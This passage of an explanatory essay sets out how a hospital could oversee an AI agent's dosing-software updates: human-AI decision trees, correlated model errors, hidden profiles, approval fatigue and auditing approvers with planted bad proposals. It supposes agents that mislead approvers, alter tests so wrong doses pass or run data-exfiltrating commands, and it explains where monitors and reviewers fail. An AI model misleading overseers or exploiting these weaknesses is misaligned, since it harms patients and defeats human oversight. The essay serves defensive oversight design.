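If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people. The tree needs an average of 1.32 people per decision, while a majority vote needs 2.32, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy rises to 92.8%.

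Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to existing judgements about skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrests and world events. Across six datasets, the rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. In five of the six, people's answers were more similar to one another's than to the AI's, so replacing one person with an AI added a more independent opinion.

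The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. Berger and colleagues still see reasons to involve people, including accountability and the possibility of unexpected AI failures. They combined stored answers instead of running the procedure live. In a real organisation, the second person would know there had been a disagreement, which could affect their judgement.

An approval process can't use the agent that made the proposal as the AI in the tree, because that agent always favours approval. Suppose each person independently misses 20% of bad updates. The first person approves 20%, and the second approves a fifth of the 80% that the first rejected, so 36% get through, compared with 20% if the hospital used one approver and no tree.

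The tree would need a separate AI that examines the raw record and can refuse. If that AI also missed 20% of bad updates, independently of the approvers, the tree would let through 10.4% of them, compared with 0.8% for three independent people who must all sign. The tree therefore suits routine proposals, for which an organisation would accept a majority vote. For a risky update, the hospital could keep all three signatures and bring in someone new when the separate AI and an approver disagree.

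The savings depend on how often the first person and the AI agree, so the savings would grow if people began reading the AI's verdict before giving their own. The hospital would see fewer disagreements and lower costs, but more bad updates would get through. Locking the AI's verdict until the first person has recorded theirs prevents this.

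## Giving approvers separate evidence

If all three approvers examine the same files before they read the agent's case, they still share a source. The hospital can instead give each approver different evidence. In the earlier example, giving one of the three approvers independent evidence cut the share of bad updates that all three missed from 11.0% to 2.5%. That result is based on the assumption that the new evidence was no more likely to mislead when the agent's case was misleading than when it was not. Evidence may fail to meet this condition even if it comes from a different author or file.

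### Four ways to separate the evidence

| What each approver receives | Shared source that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A different part of the raw record | The systems that produced the record, and anything the whole record leaves out | Reading time, and the risk that only one approver sees a decisive fact |
| Results of tests they run themselves | Whatever defines a right answer, here the hospital's dosing tables | Time and skill to design and run the tests |
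| A summary by another person | The raw record, and assumptions common in the profession | A qualified person's time for every proposal |
| A summary by another AI model | The raw record, and mistakes that AI models have in common | Little per summary, once the model has secure access to the record |

Different files can come from the same source. If one program exports both the patient list and the test results, a fault in that program could put the same error in both. Similarly, a summary by another person adds little if that person starts from the agent's two pages or asks an AI to write the first draft.

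### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and using the output that most of them produce. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

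Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

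Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to make mistakes in the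 same places.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer made some of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded that anyone who assumes independence may overestimate how much separate versions help, not that separate versions are useless. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the case for independence is too weak to treat it as an axiom.

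The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost around N times as much as one, but AI has greatly reduced the price of each. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

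Voting still helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and groups of three that voted averaged 131. But if the failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged only about 0.3.

The hospital should expect something similar if it asks three approvers to write their own dosing tests. All three may forget to test doses for children, and if they all take the correct doses from the hospital's tables, a wrong entry will make every test misleading. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. The hospital could likewise require one approver to test doses for children and another to take the correct doses from a published reference.

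### How independent is a second AI model?

A summary from another company's model is probably the cheapest separate evidence a hospital can buy. It may not be independent, though, even if the second model has a different developer and has never seen the agent's case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the independence of nine models from seven families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models.

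In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. Each model was wrong on about a third of the pairs. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

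The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the formula for pairs of approvers gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The result was between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other sets of questions. The formula based on joint misses, which suits a panel with vetoes better, gives about 2.6 for the main test.

When all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%).

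Choosing one model from each family did not help. The seven remaining models provided the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes, partly because Kohli kept the best model from each family, and the best models tended to fail on the same hard pairs. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the questions. This comparison probably favours people, because their own answers determined which answer counted as right, but it is still some reason to prefer a human summary when there is time for one. The earlier study that combined human and AI judgements also found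 that people's answers usually resembled one another more than they resembled the AI's, so a human summary may add more to an AI-written case than to another human summary.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies. The hospital therefore can't assume that better models will solve the problem.

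These percentages show why agreement between two summaries can be deceptive: if both contain the same false statement, an approver may take the second as confirmation of the first. The percentages do not measure how often two models are both wrong, which matters most for joint misses.

### Why a different developer may not help much

How often two models both accept a false statement depends on their individual error rates as well as on the correlation between their errors. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and r is the correlation, then:

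share both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The joint rate, meaning the share of false statements that both accept, is then 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false statements, the joint rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

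Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 models from five families. They inferred each model's verdicts from its internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A hospital choosing a second model should therefore weigh the model's accuracy on dosing records at least as heavily as who made it.

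An auditor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks each model separately whether "the tests included children" and whether "the tests included no children". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and two models that both do so share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the same false statement and reject its opposite.

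Adding more models eventually stops helping. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. Choosing among the models' answers could not have solved those 17 problems, however many of the models the panel included. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a faulty answer key could explain some of the failures.

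Suppose two of the hospital's three approvers read the agent's case and the third reads a second model's summary of the raw record. Each text is highly misleading for 15% of bad updates, and the approvers respond to it as before. If the two texts mislead independently, the joint miss rate is 2.5%. If their correlation is 0.39, the average in Kohli's main test, both are misleading for 7.2% of bad updates and the joint miss rate is 5.8%. This is about half of the original 11.0%, and the effective number of approvers rises from 1.4 to 1.8. The correlation for dosing summaries could be quite different, so the hospital would need to measure it.

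### Giving people subtasks instead of answers

The hospital could also split a decision into smaller questions, so that approvers work on the evidence without seeing the AI's overall answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with showing people the AI's candidate answers. The tasks included questions on science, facts and long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving someone.

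The comparison covered 122 questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. One group worked without help. Another saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. A third received subtasks that the model had written and answered those on which the model had low confidence. The model then combined all the results into a final answer.

| Accuracy | No help | Two candidate answers | Subtasks |
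|---|---|---|---|
| When the model alone was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| When the model alone was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Candidate answers helped a lot when the model was right. When it was wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time. Subtasks did not have this uneven effect, but they did not raise overall accuracy.

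It is unclear whether hiding the model's answers caused the result. Xu and colleagues attribute it to people working on subtasks without seeing those answers, but they also write that the interface showed the model's proposed answer for each subtask. People also had limited influence on the results, since the model sent them only about a fifth of the subtasks and wrote the final answers itself.

The subtasks failed completely on the 17 transcripts where the question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them covered the tutor's behaviour. Subtasks made little difference on the remaining questions, where the majority answer was right 34% of the time with subtasks and 32%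 without help.

An agent that divides its own update into checks could similarly leave out the most important question, so the hospital should write the checks itself. It should also ask every approver whether the whole update is safe for all the patients it will affect, so that nobody is responsible for only one part.

### Facts that only one approver knows

Separate evidence creates a different danger, which is that no approver may see the whole problem. Suppose the engineer learns that the update changes doses below 5 mg, the security officer sees that every test patient was at least 18, and the clinical safety lead knows that small children often receive such doses. None of these facts alone is a reason to refuse, so if the approvers never combine them, all three may sign an update that was never tested on small children.

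Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied it with groups that chose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example with a group of three. All three members know the same four points, three in favour of candidate B and one in favour of candidate A. Each also knows one more point for A that the other two do not. Each person knows three points for B and two for A, and so has reason to prefer B, but together they know four points for A and only three for B.

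Stasser and Titus found that groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time when every member received all the facts. When they divided the facts so that each person's share was biased against that candidate, discussion often failed to correct the bias. They proposed that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows and what supports the members' existing preferences.

Lu and colleagues combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Quality of group decisions by board members* reports their finding that groups often fail to share specialist information, and adds that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred beforehand. Both tendencies would favour the hospital's agent. If all the approvers have read its case, the arguments for release are the information they share, and two of them may already be inclined to sign.

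A veto helps only if the approver who knows the decisive fact recognises it as a reason to refuse. The security officer may not know that the age of the test patients matters.

Longer discussion may not solve this. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave everyone the same half of the information and divided the rest among the members. The groups spent more time on the shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

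PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people are more likely to mention what only they know if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that appointed someone to argue against the group's preference made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. That article warns that the benefit may be smaller when the decisive facts are harder to bring out.

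### A private check, a written report and the whole record

The hospital needs approvers to gather evidence separately and then combine it. It can start by assigning each approver a private check to complete before reading the agent's case or hearing from colleagues. The agent should not choose the check or know its details, such as which patients an approver will use to test the software. Each approver then records a first verdict, as before.

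Next, each approver writes a short report of what they examined, what they found and what they did not check. Everyone reads all three reports before giving a final verdict, so a fact that only one person knows reaches the others even if nobody brings it up in discussion. The reports should state facts as well as conclusions. For example, if the security officer writes "The youngest test patient was 18" instead of "No problems with the test data", the clinical safety lead learns that the update was not tested on children and has a reason to stop it.

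All three approvers also need access to the whole raw record, even though the private checks divide the work among them. With that access, the lead can look for a separate set of tests on children after reading about the test patients' ages. Access also protects against mistakes in the reports, which become a shared source once everyone has read them.

### Checks for the dosing update

The engineer runs the old and new software on 200 past prescriptions, which the hospital picks at random from patients of all ages, and investigates every dose that differs. The security officer uses the code repository and access logs to list every file the agent altered, including the tests, and confirms when the tests ran. The clinical safety lead reads the list of test patients, then calculates doses of several drugs for small children from a published reference and compares them with the software's answers.

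The table shows who could expose different kinds of misleading case through their own check.

| What is wrong with the agent's case | Engineer | Security officer | Clinical safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not mention that the tests covered only adults | Yes, if the sample includes affected children | No | Yes |
| It reports tests that never ran | No | Yes | No |
| It leaves out a change to who can override dose limits | No | Yes | No |
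| It hides that the agent altered a test to make a wrong dose pass | Yes, if the sample includes that dose | Yes | Perhaps |
| It relies on a wrong entry in the hospital's dosing tables | No, if both versions use that entry | No | Yes, if the lead checks that drug |
| It does not mention a fault that occurs only when two nurses open the same record | No | No | No |

In three rows, only one approver's check could expose the problem. Suppose each approver overlooks 20% of the problems that their check could reveal, and the others see no reason to refuse. The panel then misses 20% of the bad updates in those rows, more than the 11.0% that three readers of the same case missed in the original example. If two approvers could each find the problem independently, the panel would miss only 4%. Dividing the evidence so that nothing overlaps can therefore leave the hospital relying on one person to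 catch each kind of problem.

The hospital should have at least two different checks cover the most dangerous problems. For example, the engineer could also compare some children's doses with a published reference, using a different one from the lead's because an error in a single book could mislead them both. Nobody's check covers the last row, so the hospital would have to add a test in which two people use the software at the same time.

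If each private check and report takes 15 minutes, the three add 45 minutes to each update, or 750 hours per 1,000 updates. The hospital could reserve the full procedure for updates that affect doses and use a second model's summary for routine ones.

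## Testing the panel with proposals known to be bad

The hospital could adopt all of these measures and still not know whether its approvers catch bad updates, and it can't find out from the approval log. In the earlier example, three independent approvers sign about 693 of every 1,000 updates, and three who read the same case sign about 698. The second group lets through almost fourteen times as many bad updates, but its approval rate is only half a percentage point higher.

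A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. They may have stopped looking carefully, or the code may have improved, leaving less to comment on. Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the code had improved.

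Agreement among approvers is a poor guide to how well they catch bad proposals, so an auditor needs proposals whose right answer is already clear. A planted case is a proposal known to be bad. The auditor mixes planted cases with real proposals and measures how often approvers catch the planted ones.

### Planting a bad update

Someone outside the panel should run the test, in six steps:

1. Choose a realistic fault. Past incidents and near misses are good sources. An approver must be able to find the fault in the raw record, or the test measures luck.
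2. Have the agent write the case to its usual standard, using an altered copy of the record. If the agent notices the fault and reports it, the approvers have an easy task, so the hospital should also plant some cases in which it tells the agent to leave the fault out.
3. Prevent real harm. The release software should refuse to install a planted update, whoever signs it.
4. Record each approver's first and final verdicts separately. All three must judge every planted case, even if one has already refused it, or the auditor can't calculate their individual miss rates.
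5. Count each approver's misses and the joint misses. Some proposals known to be good should go through the same process, because an approver who refused everything would catch every planted case.
6. Debrief the approvers once all three have finished, and show them where the record revealed the fault.

Approvers should know that the hospital plants cases, but not when.

The share of bad proposals a panel catches can depend largely on which faults the proposals contain. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approved or refused an AI agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that overstepped the agent's task, such as opening a file of passwords. The command they missed most often looked routine but ran a script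 that sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the script's contents appeared in a log just above the prompt.

Good proposals also belong in the test, because reviewers can catch every bad one by rejecting too many good ones. In the game, about 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

### Planted threats at airports

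Many airports routinely test screeners with software that projects an image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Under EU rules, a screener who catches too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

These images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Panel members could similarly recognize a planted update, for example if it had no history of earlier drafts.

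Screeners catch roughly 80–90% of projected threat images, and 88% at the airport in this study. Fortune (2017) reported that screening had failed about 80% of the time in undercover tests at US airports, and 95% of the time in a similar investigation two years earlier. The figures are not directly comparable, since they come from different countries and an undercover test also depends on equipment and procedures. The agency that runs US airport screening also found deficiencies in its covert testing in 2015, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a good score on these images as proof that screeners would catch a real weapon.

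Planting cases can also change what people notice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the most frequently planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9% in the ordinary trials. In another, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Students who received feedback on the planted trials were more accurate overall, which supports debriefing the panel promptly.

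If approvers respond like the students, planted cases about missing child tests will make them better at noticing those, but perhaps no better at noticing a change to access rights. The hospital should therefore vary the faults. It should also expect its results to overstate somewhat how often approvers catch bad proposals, because planting cases makes bad proposals more common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people detect targets less often when targets are rare. If 50 of 1,000 updates are bad, adding 60 planted cases raises the share of bad proposals from 5% to about 10%.

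### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test of approvals. Claude Code previously asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, an automated check reviews these actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it was harmless.

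The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check caught 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the people who get through 50 prompts may also be those who click fastest, which could explain some of the decline.

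Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason for caution than a developer who might lose a database. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The article also gives no rate of wrongful refusals for either side in this experiment, so the catch rates don't show which side made better decisions overall.

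Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they had chosen their own mode and may have differed in other ways. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

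The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hospital approver would catch a bad update. Players of the browser game caught about two-thirds of threats, but they knew to look for them, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats.

### What the human check added

Anthropic also reports how the catches overlapped, which makes it possible to calculate what a person would add to the automated check. The table gives the remaining numbers.

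| | Automated check caught it | Automated check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person caught it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person missed it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either check can stop a command, a second check helps only by catching commands that the first one misses. The 137 commands that both caught would have been stopped without the person. The person caught six others, which raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

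People caught 6 (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the commands were unrelated to one another. One plausible explanation is that some commands were hard for both people and the check to recognise. The result would be less certain if the 116 misses came from only a few types of command.

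The order of the checks affects how useful each one appears, although the pair catches the same 943 commands either way. Adding the automated check after the person raises the share caught from 13.6% to 89.6%, a gain of 76 percentage points. Adding the person after the automated check raises the share by 0.6 points.

An organisation adding an approver should therefore look for someone who catches what the others miss, even if that person catches less overall. A person who caught only 58 commands, fewer than half as many as the testers did, would have halved the number that got through if the automated check had missed all 58. For the same reason, the hospital should judge a new approver on the planted cases that the existing panel signed.

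Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that users depend on. A dosing update is more like such a change than like one of 50 prompts in an afternoon.

### Many small approvals or a few larger ones

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a few months earlier. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can discuss than with a stream of commands. But these rates don't show how many bad plans or commands people catch, because a user may reject a plan only to change a detail, and most commands are probably safe.

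Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Prompts may give users too little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files, and concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything.

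The hospital can reduce this problem by asking for approval of a whole update, with its effects on doses, instead of each file the agent changes. It can then leave routine steps to automated checks.

Long sessions do not always make people less accurate. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly improved as a session went on. They could take as long as they needed on each image, and they may have cared more about the result than laboratory participants do. The same paper cites a study of 22 baggage screeners who set their own pace and showed little decline. Approvers may also stay alert for longer if nobody hurries them.

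Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage can outlast a session. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice the agent's mistakes. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions that are much harder to follow.

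That position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, so it can't show whether approvers lose skill over months. The hospital could investigate this by planting equally difficult bad proposals throughout the year. It could also keep approvers in practice by regularly having them review some updates without the agent's justification.

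Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses a planted case could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. An approver whose bonus depends on planted cases has a reason to look for signs of a test and to refuse anything unusual. The hospital should therefore use the results to fix the process and keep them out of pay decisions.

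### Experts who scored the work themselves first

Experts did better when they judged the work before they saw the AI's opinion, although the task was also very different. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten measures. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with instructions to verify them. They did not know that the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers discarded eight planted errors that were disputed or impossible to verify from the video, which left 26.

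The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They caught 51% of the errors that made a score too high, which are the closest equivalent to recommending a bad proposal.

Experts did not necessarily adopt the errors they failed to flag. They revised their own scores in only 21% of the instances where they saw a planted error. An approver might likewise fail to criticise the AI's case but still refuse the update, which is another reason to record first and final verdicts separately.

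On the scores the researchers had left alone, the experts agreed more with one another after seeing the AI's opinion. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their scores also became more accurate, so the increased agreement was probably a good sign here.

### An audit with 60 planted cases

Suppose the hospital plants 60 bad updates over a year, and each of its three approvers signs 18 of them, a miss rate of 30%. If the approvers were independent, all three would sign 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 60, or about 1.6 of the updates. Instead, they all sign nine. The invented results look like this:

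| Approvers who signed the bad update | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 30 |
| One | 26.5 | 15 |
| Two | 11.3 | 6 |
| All three | 1.6 | 9 |

The panel agreed on 39 of the 60 cases, while independent approvers would have agreed on about 22. All three caught the fault in 30 cases, which might reassure a manager, but all three missed it in the other 9 (the last row). Where every approver must sign, a bad proposal passes only when all three miss the fault, and this happened more than five times as often as it would have with independent approvers.

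Nine joint misses in 60 is a rate of 15%. The formula based on joint misses gives an effective number of approvers of ln(0.15) / ln(0.30), or about 1.6. If the approvers were independent and each had a true miss rate of 30%, nine or more joint misses would occur less than once in 10,000 audits, so the overlap is almost certainly real.

Its size is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 7% to 27%. If the 30% individual rate is exact, that interval corresponds to an effective number between 1.1 and 2.2. The auditor can account for the uncertainty in both rates by repeatedly drawing 60 cases at random from the original 60, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the number each time. Each draw should keep the three verdicts on a case together, because the audit measures how they overlap.

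If the audit had found no joint misses in its 60 planted cases, the true rate could still be about 5%, because a panel with that rate would produce the same result about one time in 20. At that rate, two or three of the hospital's 50 real bad updates would reach patients. The hospital would need about 300 planted cases without a joint miss to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence.

Planting 300 cases in one year would take a lot of time and teach approvers to expect bad updates. The hospital could instead combine several years' results if the procedure, the agent and the difficulty of the planted cases have stayed much the same. Even 60 cases take 60 hours of approvers' time, at 20 minutes per approver for each case.

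### What to change after the audit

The pattern of misses helps the hospital decide what to fix.

| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Each approver misses many cases, but joint misses are close to the number expected from independence | Too little time, knowledge or usable evidence | Send fewer requests, train approvers and make the record easier to check |
| Many more joint misses than expected | A shared source, or a fault that is hard for everyone | Trace what the approvers relied on, then give at least one of them separate evidence |
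| Right first verdicts but wrong final ones | The AI's case or colleagues talk approvers out of correct refusals | Enforce the rule that a changed verdict needs a fact from the raw record |
| Joint misses mostly involve one kind of fault | The private checks don't cover it well | Add two different checks that could expose it |
| More misses late in a session | Fatigue or hurry | Limit the queue, add breaks and let approvers set their own pace |
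| Many refusals of good updates | Unclear standards or missing facts | Agree on grounds for refusal and add the missing facts to the case |
| No joint misses | Possibly none, or the faults were too easy | Keep the procedure and plant harder, more varied faults |

In the example, the hospital would start with the nine bad proposals that all three approvers failed to catch. If all three relied on the agent's account of the tests in most of these cases, the clinical safety lead should get the test results directly. If they examined separate records and still missed the same faults, the hospital should look for knowledge that all three lack.

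After making the change, the hospital should plant a new set of cases of similar difficulty. A fall from nine joint misses to four would be encouraging, but with only 60 cases in each audit it could easily be due to chance. A fall to one would be much stronger evidence. The hospital should also check that individual misses and wrongful refusals have not risen.
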